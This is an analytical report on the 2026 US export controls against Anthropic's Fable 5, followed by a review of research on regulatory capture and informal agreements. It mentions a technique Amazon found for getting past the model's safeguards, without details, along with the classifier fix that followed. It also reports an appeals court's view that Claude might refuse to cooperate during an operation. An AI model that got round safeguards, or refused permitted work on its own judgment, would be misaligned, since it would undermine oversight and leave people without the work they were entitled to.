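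The officials' complaint about the executive order is weak if they meant its formal terms, because the order was voluntary and ten days old, and agencies had not yet designed the review framework it called for. But several sources told Fox Business the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test, so the company probably knew officials expected unusual care.

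Anthropic's own words partly explain the charge that it brushed off the problem. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, called the flaws the model had found minor and the order a misunderstanding. A company can argue that a weakness does not justify a recall and still be willing to fix it, but an official who has just asked for the model's withdrawal could easily hear that argument as a refusal.

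### What Jassy's call did

The call took a technical finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in a day, but not to the people best placed to assess it. AI models are tested by the Commerce Department's centre, CAISI, which already had an agreement with Anthropic, and not by the Treasury. Bessent got the warning because he had led the government's response to Mythos, which he feared could help hackers attack banks. Companies also trusted him, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

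Officials had good reason to take Amazon seriously. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose if the government damaged the company, so by Kydd's reasoning about mediators, its warning was easier to believe than a competitor's. David Sacks, the White House adviser, described the source as a highly credible partner of both sides. Amazon's credibility gave Bessent reason to believe it had found something, but no way to judge how much a hacker would gain.

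Anthropic said that a hacker would gain almost nothing. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, some from competitors, could find the same software flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government had overreacted. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls.

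A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests before acting, and officials may have known something outsiders did not. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Based on the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that this weakness was minor.

### Why officials discounted Anthropic's answer

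Being right did not help Anthropic much on the Friday. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company and the officials "just speak in different languages". Fortune (2026) observed that Anthropic had criticised the administration's policies and that Amodei had not courted Trump as other technology executives had.

Anthropic's financial interests could also explain the officials' disbelief, apart from any dislike of the company. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just launched its most important product, so officials could reasonably expect it to call any weakness minor, whether or not that was true. As in the earlier example about assurances, they treated Anthropic as a contact who would vouch either way.

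They had some evidence against that view, since the company had given up sales in April by keeping Mythos from the public. An official who knew Anthropic's engineers well might have remembered this and asked one of them how bad the new problem was. Amodei's opinion, which he gave while arguing with cabinet secretaries, was much less useful than an engineer's answer would have been.

Poor relations also made outside evidence less persuasive to officials. According to Axios, the administration regarded one expert whom Anthropic enlisted as a "radical Democrat", which gave officials a political reason to ignore the expert's technical opinion. However, most of the claims about clashing personalities come from anonymous officials, and blaming Anthropic's rudeness is convenient for a government facing criticism over a legally doubtful order.

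### The engineers and the change of negotiator

The work that ended the dispute happened in official meetings between assigned staff rather than through informal ties, although Anthropic and government testers had worked together for nearly two years and some of them presumably knew each other. According to a US official, the company's engineers arrived wanting to show they had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA told them their changes were not good enough, and Anthropic made further changes.

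The result was a better classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that the new classifier stops the technique Amazon found in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If they thought this even of the old safeguards, the government's testers may have disagreed with its cabinet secretaries about whether a recall was necessary.

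Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, became more prominent as the talks went on. He met Lutnick, who addressed the 26 June letter to him. People interviewed for *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) said that Amodei took a hands-off role in the talks with the Commerce Department and that this reduced friction.

The dates fit poorly with the idea that a friendlier negotiator rescued the company. Brown and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's policy chief, were already on calls with Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, on Saturday 13 June, according to Quartz (2026), but the talks stalled three days later. Trump's attitude softened after he had been with Amodei, not Brown, at the G7 summit in France. By 19 June, a week before the first clearance, he was saying that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly",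 according to *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat* (Constantin, 2026).

One source told Axios that nobody had ever replaced Amodei, and thought Brown was useful because he could go line by line with government specialists through how the models behave under stress. If so, Anthropic gained more from sending someone who could answer technical questions than someone likeable. Brown had only become known in Washington that summer, so he cannot have relied on old friendships. His working relationship with Lutnick seems to have come out of the negotiation.

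### Other explanations for the controls

By June, Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon for months. The company wanted its military contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that on 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk.

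The export controls could have been another punishment of Anthropic. Hegseth publicly compared them with his department's break with the company, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. In August, federal judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon's designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Her ruling concerned a different department's decision, but it makes retaliation a more plausible motive for the export controls.

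Sacks and a White House official both denied any connection. Axios reported that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Amodei in April, and that both sides tried to keep the Pentagon fight separate from the company's other dealings with the government. Axios also reported that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos. The Pentagon fight probably made officials more willing to think badly of Anthropic, but it does not explain why they acted that week.

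Anthropic's handling of Project Glasswing is a stronger alternative explanation to the Amazon call. Several weeks before Fable's release, the company gave the government a list of 111 organisations it wanted to add, and the administration approved them. Anthropic later told officials that about 50 more had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut that company off quickly when the government asked, according to a source close to Anthropic.

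The Washington Post reported that this damaged officials' trust and that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If that is right, Jassy's call may have determined when the government acted more than whether it did. Gizmodo pointed out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, whose account makes Amazon less responsible. But Axios, citing the White House, also reports that the administration had threatened controls over the foreign organisation a couple of weeks earlier. A written rule on who could add names to the list, and with how much notice, might have prevented that quarrel.

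At least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, so the government would probably have heard about the problem by Friday without Jassy's call. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's later analysis contradicts this. The five companies' reports would be strong evidence if each had tested Fable independently, but would add nothing if their executives were only repeating Amazon's news.

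Too many things changed between 12 and 30 June to say which ended the controls. Anthropic improved its safeguards, Brown took a larger part, Trump met Amodei, security experts protested and allies complained. OpenAI, which was on better terms with the White House, is a rough comparison. It limited its release of GPT-5.6 that month after a government request and did not face export controls. However, GPT-5.6 was not yet on general release, so OpenAI had no product to recall, and it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

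Anthropic had testing agreements, nearly two years of joint work and regular contact with at least five parts of the government, and none of this prevented the breakdown. The case therefore counts against the idea that frequent contact is enough to prevent one. It cannot show how often private calls lead to good or bad decisions, because calls that officials handle sensibly rarely make the news.

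### What a formal reporting channel would have changed

If Amazon's researchers had been able to send a written report to Anthropic and CAISI at the same time, under a procedure both sides had already accepted, government testers would have seen the finding before a cabinet secretary did. Anthropic, which says the government gave it only verbal evidence, would have had a document to answer. A message log would also have shown who contacted whom on Friday and whether anyone refused to fix anything.

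The procedure would have needed a scale of severity, and the industry had none. After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed four questions about any technique for getting past a model's safeguards:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much work an attacker needs to make use of it;
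- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first question. It might score higher on the last, since Amazon's team found it within two days of the release. Officials could still have disagreed with the company about the total, but they would have had to say which score they disputed, and an engineer could then have tested that score.

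Advance notice helps prevent factual mistakes. In the Pentagon case, Judge Lin found that officials had misunderstood how Anthropic's technology works and that the company could have "readily dispelled" the error if they had let it respond, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. A 90-minute deadline with no details gave the company about as little chance to reply usefully.

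With a published procedure, other labs would also have known what to expect. OpenAI was holding daily technical discussions about releasing its own model but could not see into Anthropic's talks, and a procedure would have let it prepare for the same questions. Instead, companies had to work out which officials mattered and what would satisfy them.

If the weakness had been as dangerous as officials feared, a report waiting in a formal channel's queue could have given attackers several more days, and Jassy's call would have been the better route. A sensible procedure would let anyone phone officials in an emergency, then require technical staff to examine the claim before the government made a lasting decision. Only a procedure that Congress had made binding could have stopped a president determined to act. Anthropic has asked for a process of that kind to be written into law.

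The commitments so far are mostly Anthropic's own. In its June announcement, the company promised to give government partners earlier access to important models and their safeguards, and to tell them about significant weaknesses. It also opened a public programme for researchers to report problems with Fable 5 and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. These steps should make it easier to warn Anthropic, but they put no duty on an official who hears a warning from somebody else.

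### Relations since June

Brown's standing at the Commerce Department kept improving. At a G20 meeting in North Carolina in early September, Lutnick introduced him to a room of ministers, and Brown praised a Trump post supporting data centres. Lutnick said in an interview that week that "we trust Anthropic" and that "they've done what we asked," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

The Pentagon disagreed. On 3 September its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, who had helped lead the failed negotiations over military use, posted that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). As in the earlier example of the three agencies, a good relationship with one department did not bind another.

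Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown came out on 12 September, and Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax. Three days after the essay, Brown spoke by video with Michael and Lutnick about AI safety risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. This personal contact continued despite the public quarrel between Brown's chief executive and the president, but the Pentagon's stance on Anthropic did not change, an official there said.

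The courts have had more effect on that policy than the conversations. The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, and Judge Lin's August ruling struck down the company's designation under one of them. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought that the department could reasonably fear Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation, and that the second law, unlike the first, did not require bad motive by the company.

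In November a source told Reuters that Brown planned to donate to Trump's investment accounts for children, and Trump said he had "a lot of respect" for Amodei, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's Tom Brown plans to donate to Trump's investment accounts for kids*. But on 18 November the government's lawyers urged the full appeals court not to rehear Anthropic's case, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

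## Does closeness to a company make officials enforce rules less strictly?

Officials often go easier on a company they hope to join, or on the clients of a firm they used to work for. But officials who later move into industry can also be tougher overall than their colleagues. Both findings come from older fields of regulation, where researchers have thousands of recorded decisions to compare. In AI there are only a few cases, and outsiders can seldom tell whether officials treat a company mildly because they like its staff or because it has started to comply, as Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had.

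### Capture and distance

A captured regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* traces the theory of capture to a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, who saw the state's power as a possible resource or threat to every industry. Companies therefore have good reason to try to control that power, and they don't need bribes to do so. An official who hears from companies every day and from the public once a year may come to see most problems as the companies do.

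*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) found three separate kinds of capture among Australian nursing home inspectors: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems that homes had in meeting the standards, and not being tough. An inspector could sympathise with a home that was short of nurses and still insist that it hire some. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. Past jobs did not predict identification or sympathy, but hopes of a future job in the industry did. These results concern inspectors' attitudes, which may differ from what they do when they find a breach.

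Relational distance is how little contact, background and acquaintance two parties share. In 1976, the sociologist Donald Black predicted that people would use formal law more readily against those more distant from them. You would probably talk to a neighbour whose tree fell on your fence if you were friends, but you might call a lawyer if you had never spoken.

The distance between officials and a company is supposed to predict how they enforce a rule, not whose interests they serve. An inspector who phones a mine manager she knows and gets a faulty fan replaced that afternoon has enforced the rule, perhaps better than a prosecutor could have in a year. If the manager does nothing and she lets the matter drop, she may well have been captured by the company. Neither case involves a prosecution, so counting prosecutions can't distinguish them.

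### Ninety-six Australian regulators

In *Of Manners Gentle*, Grabosky and Braithwaite (1986) tested Black's prediction on most of Australia's major business regulators. They approached 101 agencies and interviewed senior officers at 96 of them, which oversaw businesses from butchers' shops to banks. They coded 127 variables for each agency and looked for those that predicted its number of convictions in the three years to July 1984. About a third of the agencies had not prosecuted anyone in the three years before the interviews.

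Most of the hypotheses failed. Agencies with greater legal powers did not enforce more strictly, and neither an agency's age nor a long history of conservative government in its state made a clear difference. Closeness predicted convictions much better than these factors did.

| Measure of closeness | Median convictions, closer agencies | Median convictions, more distant agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Companies overseen | 0 (50 or fewer) | 30.5 (more than 1,000) |
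| Industries overseen | 2.5 (one) | 10.5 (several) |
| Inspectors' contact with the same companies | 0.5 (regular) | 15 (no ongoing relationship) |
| Inspectors with an industry background | 1.5 (more than half) | 10 (less than a quarter) |

Large agencies win more convictions partly because they have more staff. When convictions were compared per 100 staff, the difference by industry background disappeared, which counts against the common belief that hiring from industry makes a regulator lenient. The difference by regular contact grew, to a median of 0.4 convictions per 100 staff at agencies with such contact and 37 at agencies without it.

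But that difference came almost entirely from 16 agencies that oversaw mostly very large companies, such as banks, broadcasters and mining firms. Among the other agencies, those with regular contact won 35.5 convictions per 100 staff, nearly the same rate as the 37 won by those without it. All 16 of the big-company agencies had regular contact, so the survey could not show how inspectors without it would treat very large companies. Australia's Reserve Bank had never prosecuted a trading bank, perhaps because its officers knew the bankers well, or perhaps because banks make formidable opponents.

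Regulators had reason to be wary of big companies even without personal ties to them. The Trade Practices Commission, the only agency with a clear policy of pursuing large companies first, lost a case against Australia's biggest transport firms. Its legal costs exceeded its annual budget, and it decided not to appeal. Officials also had a more charitable reason for going easy on large companies, as 60% thought these were more likely than small ones to obey the law and only 3% thought the reverse.

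The number of companies an agency oversaw still predicted its convictions after Grabosky and Braithwaite allowed for company size. They assumed that every agency faced more offences than it could prosecute, and mentioned a survey in which 32% of petrol pumps in the Australian Capital Territory gave short measure. That assumption is reasonable for petrol stations but harder to believe of an agency that oversees a few dozen companies. Such an agency may find fewer breaches. Grabosky and Braithwaite took no position on whether closeness was good or bad, since officials on good terms with a company may get more from it by persuasion.

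### Tough lawyers and lenient patent examiners

The prospect of a job in industry could make an official either stricter or more lenient. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) calls these the human capital and rent-seeking hypotheses. Under the human capital hypothesis, employers want skilled people, so an ambitious official shows skill by winning difficult cases. Under the rent-seeking hypothesis, employers want favours or influence, so the official goes easy on them or spends her time making friends.

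The researchers traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. These lawyers worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007, and about 31% of the lawyers later left for private law firms. The researchers counted a lawyer as tough if the SEC collected large damages, or if the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution or charged the company's chief executive.

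Lawyers who later joined law firms won larger damages in cases that included them, but did not otherwise differ from their colleagues. The difference was clearer for those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. For each additional case in the sample that a lawyer's future firm had defended, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive were 7.4% more likely.

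The researchers also found some signs of rent-seeking. A few enforcement outcomes were weaker when lawyers who later joined these specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or went to firms with many former SEC staff. The best lawyers may both win more cases and get better job offers, though the researchers tried to control for ability.

A larger problem is that nobody outside the SEC could see which cases it chose not to bring. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, raised this in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached litigation. An official who persuaded colleagues to drop an investigation would not appear in the lawyers' data.

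Patent examiners' decisions are easier to track, because the US patent office records who decided each application and which law firm submitted it. Examiners often leave to work for those firms. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) compares how the same examiner treated different firms, using more than a million applications. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical speciality, so examiners probably didn't pick easy cases from their future employers.

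An examiner might favour a firm because she admires its work, and the firm might then hire her because they get on. Tabakovic and Wollmann made several checks that count against this:

- Examiners also granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, where they might have hoped to work.
- The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring.
- Examiners who later left favoured firms near their old universities, where they were likely to find jobs, while examiners who stayed did not.

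Patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a rough sign of lower quality. This is strong evidence that the hope of a job affected decisions. The examiners and firms didn't need an explicit deal, because both knew where examiners tended to go next.

### Why the findings conflict

These two studies mostly measure different things. The SEC study measures how tough a lawyer was on average across all her cases, while the patent study measures whether an examiner favoured particular firms. In an invented example, an SEC lawyer wins damages 30% above average in nine cases but 50% below average in a tenth, against a client of the firm she wants to join. Her damages are still 22% above average overall, so she looks tough in a study of averages even though she did the firm a large favour.

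This may not be the whole explanation. deHaan and colleagues looked for softer treatment of firms that had defended cases alongside a lawyer's future employer, but did not report finding it. The jobs also differ. A trial lawyer faces an opponent in public, where defence firms can see how good she is. Those firms may even benefit from a tough SEC, because worried companies hire more lawyers. A patent examiner works at a desk under a supervisor who usually approves whatever she submits, and a firm that wants a patent gains nothing if she rejects its application.

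In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) tried to measure how much outside jobs tempt officials who are still in government. Federal law bars senior officials from contacting their old agency on anyone's behalf for a year after they leave. Officials count as senior if their basic pay reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Using records on 22 million federal employees, the researchers found suspiciously many salaries just below the threshold in 33 agencies. They estimate that 49% of staff in those agencies gave up pay, about $6,400 on average, to avoid the restriction.

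SEC staff were exempt from this rule until 2013. After it applied to them, attorneys above the threshold increased their enforcement. Their prospects outside government had worsened because the law changed, so this is better evidence of cause than comparing people who left with people who stayed. The finding also points in the opposite direction from the earlier SEC study. Both could be right if lawyers who hope to leave start fewer cases but fight hard in the ones they start.

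*Caught in the Revolving Door*, a study of the US Department of Agriculture, found that companies got faster approval for new crops just before a regulator left to lobby for them, but gained no advantage afterwards. Firms in this industry apparently benefited more from a regulator's hope of being hired than from her contacts after they hired her.

Senior officials may behave differently. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) followed the whole careers of senior federal regulators and found that those who moved between government and business enforced more strictly. A summary of the same project, which lists Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang as the researchers, suggests that these officials regulate actively to show future employers that they are competent. The head of an agency builds a public reputation, which an ordinary examiner cannot do. Kalmenovitz therefore worked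 on studies with opposite results, so the disagreement is not simply between opposing groups of researchers.

Many officials who move to companies never had an opportunity to do them a favour. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (Eckstein et al., CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that of 6,430 directors and executives at the largest listed American companies, 495 had worked in government, and only 128 of those had stayed in the same sector. A retired general on a retailer's board, for example, probably never had the chance to be lenient to the retailer. Counting former officials at AI companies therefore reveals little about enforcement unless the count shows which of them had power over those companies.

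### Reviewers who had worked for the auditor

Officials can also be lenient because of where they used to work. *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) examined more than 19,000 reviews by SEC accountants, who read companies' financial statements and send the companies questions. Most of these accountants used to work for one of the four firms that audit most public companies. The study used freedom of information requests to learn the backgrounds of more than 250 of them.

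They then looked at statements that companies later had to correct, so there was an error to find in each one. Review teams were about 30% less likely to catch it if they included someone who had worked for the company's auditor. McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, which describes the published version, gives a larger gap, with connected teams flagging 16% to 19% of errors and other teams flagging 32%. Connected reviewers asked fewer questions about the part of the accounts that was wrong and accepted the company's answers more readily. The effect began to fade after reviewers had been at the SEC for three to five years.

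This tie was rather weak, because the reviewers were checking their old firm's clients, not the firm itself. Toynbee suspects that the bias is unconscious. Shared training could also explain it, since someone who learned accounting at a firm may find its habits normal and miss what an outsider would question. By contrast, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in outcomes for SEC lawyers who had worked at private law firms, but they had much less data on this. Toynbee still sees an advantage in hiring from industry, because those hires know where the greatest risks are.

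### The Boeing 737 MAX

Some regulators let a company's own staff do part of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did this with the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner it certified in March 2017. Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, carried out certification work for the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries. The House Transportation Committee (2020) found "inherent conflicts of interest" in this arrangement.

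The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing 189 people. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after six minutes, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

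In a Boeing simulator test, a company pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not give this information to the FAA, according to the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The committee also found several occasions on which authorised representatives failed to alert the FAA to possible safety problems. Doing so would have meant reporting their own employer while it was rushing to finish the aircraft.

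The case is stronger evidence against delegation than against friendship, because the authorised representatives depended on Boeing for their wages, which is a much stronger tie than an old acquaintance. The committee also blamed production pressure, faulty technical assumptions and concealment by Boeing, so nobody can say how much delegation contributed, and one case cannot show how often delegation fails. Democratic staff wrote the report, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane*. The FAA replied that its certification processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*.

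The FAA also sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. So having experts who could find problems was not enough when managers would not act on their findings. The internal teams that AI companies promised in the White House accord will be in much the same position as Boeing's representatives, except that the FAA could take away a representative's authority.

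### The argument for cooperative regulators

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite defend close relations between regulators and companies under certain conditions. In their 1991 article *Tripartism*, they argue that the features of regulation that encourage cooperation also encourage capture and corruption. An inspector who deals with one industry for years and has discretion over how to respond to breaches can build trust, but can also abuse it. Rotating inspectors or limiting their discretion may prevent some capture, but will also lose some cooperation.

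The case for cooperation depends on repeated meetings. If a company and an inspector meet only once, the company has good reason to hide its problems, and the inspector has good reason to assume the worst and punish whatever she finds. If they meet every month, a company that admits a fault can expect help with it, and an inspector who helps can expect to hear about later faults, including some she would never have found by searching.

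This works only if the company knows what will happen when it cheats. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore propose an "enforcement pyramid". The regulator begins with persuasion, moves up through warnings and fines if the company does not respond, and can finally take away its licence. When the company complies, the regulator returns to persuasion. Many regulators use only part of this pyramid. Grabosky and Braithwaite classed 17 of the Australian agencies as "benign big guns", which typically had enormous powers over companies but never used them. A company that has noticed this has little reason to fear losing its licence.

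Ayres and Braithwaite also want a third party to watch the regulator and the company. A public interest group, such as one representing nursing home residents, would see the same information as the regulator, take part in negotiations and be able to go to court if the regulator would not. An inspector could then be friendly with a home's manager and still find it hard to ignore a serious breach. They also conclude that some forms of capture are desirable. For example, an inspector might overlook a trivial breach in return for the company fixing a dangerous one.

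*Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that this proposal underestimates the subtle ways interest groups exert influence. A watchdog needs money and has aims of its own, so a company might win it over too. Nielsen and Parker, in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, accept that substantial evidence supports the policy ideas but point out that researchers have rarely tested the theory as a whole. John Braithwaite still favors personal contact. In ANZSOG's *Why regulators need to get back on the beat* (2023), he and Valerie Braithwaite urge regulators to resume meeting people in person after the pandemic.

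### When friends detect and strangers decide

Closeness might help officials find breaches but also make them reluctant to punish. To see how these effects combine, suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company gains 10 from breaking a rule and faces a fine of 50. The expected fine is 50 times the chance of detection times the chance of a penalty after detection. A company that cares only about money will comply if the expected fine is more than 10.

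| Who detects and who decides | Chance of detection | Chance of a penalty after detection | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers do both | 20% | 90% | 9 |
| Friends do both | 40% | 40% | 8 |
| Friends detect, strangers decide | 40% | 90% | 18 |

Friends find twice as many breaches as strangers, but they punish so few of them that the company's expected fine is slightly lower. Neither group alone deters the breach. If friends look for breaches and strangers set the penalty, the expected fine rises to 18 and the company does better to comply. Lawmakers could also deter the company in all three cases by raising the fine to 63.

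Dividing the work helps only if the friends report what they find. If they report only half of it, the expected fine falls from 18 back to 9. The arrangement also depends on friends being better at detection, and the study of SEC accountants found the opposite. If ties reduced detection by 30%, from 20% to 14%, the expected fine would be 6.3 if strangers decided and 2.8 if friends did.

Which of these assumptions is right probably depends on how officials get their information. The SEC's reviewers started from documents that companies had to file, so a friendly relationship gave them little extra information and perhaps made them read less carefully. An inspector who relies on what people tell her may miss much more if she doesn't know them.

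Companies may also not reason as the example assumes. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed 410 chief executives of nursing homes, which are small organisations, and compared their answers with compliance records. Executives who thought detection was more likely complied somewhat better, but compliance did not depend on how likely or severe they thought punishment would be. If AI executives are similar, the friends' 40% detection rate matters more than their leniency, and the example underrates the friends. However, regulators had only a narrow range of sanctions for nursing homes, and a chief executive with billions of dollars at stake in a product launch may pay more attention to the penalty.

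### Testers who cannot fine anyone

Staff at CAISI and UK AISI have no penalties to withhold, as a prosecutor does, but they could still be lenient when they decide what to test, how long to keep attacking a safeguard that seems to hold, how serious a flaw is and whether to accept the company's explanation of it. The SEC's accountants make similar judgments, so the finding about them probably applies to AI better than the other findings do. A former OpenAI researcher who tests an OpenAI model may skip the same questions her old colleagues would have skipped. An institute could check this by giving the same model to two teams, one with former employees of the company and one without, and comparing the flaws they find.

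The patent study applies to government testers who hope for jobs at AI companies. Patent examiners earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years at the office, and patent lawyers in private firms can start on up to $160,000. AI companies offer some government testers millions of dollars, so testers could be much more tempted to please them. But a law firm wants examiners to approve patents, whereas a lab hires people to attack its own models and may be impressed by a government tester who breaks one. A tester who wants such a job therefore has good reason to find serious flaws, just as the tough SEC lawyers had good reason to win cases, but less reason to insist on publishing those flaws or delaying a launch.

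The Australian survey is harder to apply, although the institutes would fit among the agencies closest to the companies they regulated. They deal regularly with a few very large companies in one industry, and Australian agencies like that hardly ever prosecuted. But the institutes also depend on the companies for access, which could make them lenient too, so an institute's leniency is not by itself evidence that friendships have weakened it.

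The June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models roughly fits Black's prediction. The government's testers kept working with the company's engineers, while more distant cabinet secretaries used export controls. But only the secretaries had the legal power to use those controls, so it is hard to tell whether distance or power explains the difference. Company size and regular contact were similarly hard to separate in Australia.

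The dispute also shows a drawback of letting strangers decide. In the invented example, strangers punish only real breaches, but in June distant officials forced a recall over a weakness that was probably minor. A company that expects this kind of response will tell its friends in government less. If detection then falls from 40% to 20%, the expected fine returns to 9, the same as if the company had no friends in government.

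## Can personal ties hold parties to an agreement that no court enforces?

Personal ties can hold parties to an agreement that no court enforces when each side gains more from future dealings with the other than from breaking the agreement. That often changes when the people who made the agreement change jobs, or when breaking it suddenly becomes more profitable. Labs' testing agreements and safety pledges are mostly voluntary, so a court is unlikely to penalize a lab that abandons one.

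Economists use the term "relational contract" for an understanding that people keep for the sake of future dealings. It can cover things too vague for a court to enforce. For example, a lab might promise to tell government testers about "anything worrying" in a new model. A lawyer would struggle to define that, but an engineer and a tester who have worked together for two years may agree in nearly every case on what counts.

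### What future dealings are worth

Take a lab that has promised testers two weeks with each new model before release. (The numbers here are invented.) Keeping the promise brings the lab benefits worth 2 a year, such as useful reports on flaws and early news of official plans. Breaking it once, to launch ahead of a rival, would gain the lab 10, but the testers would then stop dealing with it. The lab counts next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's, the year after at 0.9 of that, and so on. Its future dealings with the testers are therefore worth:

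2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.9³ + … = 2 × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 18

Since 18 is more than 10, the lab keeps its promise.

Now suppose the understanding exists only between a few people, and each year there is a 30% chance that they leave and it lapses. Each year's benefits then count for only 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, of the previous year's. Future dealings are worth 2 × 0.63 ÷ 0.37, or about 3.4, so the lab does better by breaking its promise.

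| Situation | Value of future dealings | Gain from breaking the promise | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people stay | 18 | 10 | Yes |
| 30% yearly chance that they leave | 3.4 | 10 | No |
| Same chance, but successors take over the understanding four times in five | 11 | 10 | Just |
| The same people stay, but beating the rival is worth more | 18 | 30 | No |

With a gain of 10, the parties keep the promise only if the yearly chance of losing the understanding is below about 7%. That would roughly require the same people to stay for 13 or 14 years, and hardly anyone in AI stays that long. The American testing centre lost two directors between April and July 2026.

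The problem in the third row of the table may be easy to remedy. If a departing official introduces her successor to the lab's engineers and leaves a note of what they agreed, the understanding may outlast her. But a handover doesn't help when the temptation to break the agreement grows. That problem, in the last row, is probably more serious for AI safety, because the reward for launching first may be greatest for the most powerful models, which also most need testing.

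### Handshakes and written terms

The legal scholar Stewart Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers, mostly in Wisconsin, for *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), the classic study of how businesses manage without courts. When a deal went wrong, the businessmen usually telephoned each other and worked something out without mentioning the contract. One packaging manufacturer checked samples of its orders from the 1950s and found that in 60% to 75% of them, depending on the year, the two companies had not agreed on terms or had not made a binding contract.

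Personal ties helped enforce agreements. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have known each other for decades, and the salesman could share or withhold gossip about shortages and price rises. People were more willing to sue once a relationship was over, for example when a manufacturer ended a dealer's franchise. This fits the worked example, since someone with no future dealings to protect has no reason to hold back.

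The businessmen Macaulay studied mostly traded familiar goods, and they could still sue as a last resort. A government tester usually can't sue, so it matters whether informal understandings work better or worse when formal rules back them.

*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) shows mathematically that a written contract can either undermine an informal promise or help sustain it. In its model, an employer can pay bonuses under a written formula, at her own discretion, or both. A good written formula can make the discretionary bonus impossible to sustain, because an employer who breaks her word can fall back on the formula. In other cases, neither kind of bonus works alone, but the two work together.

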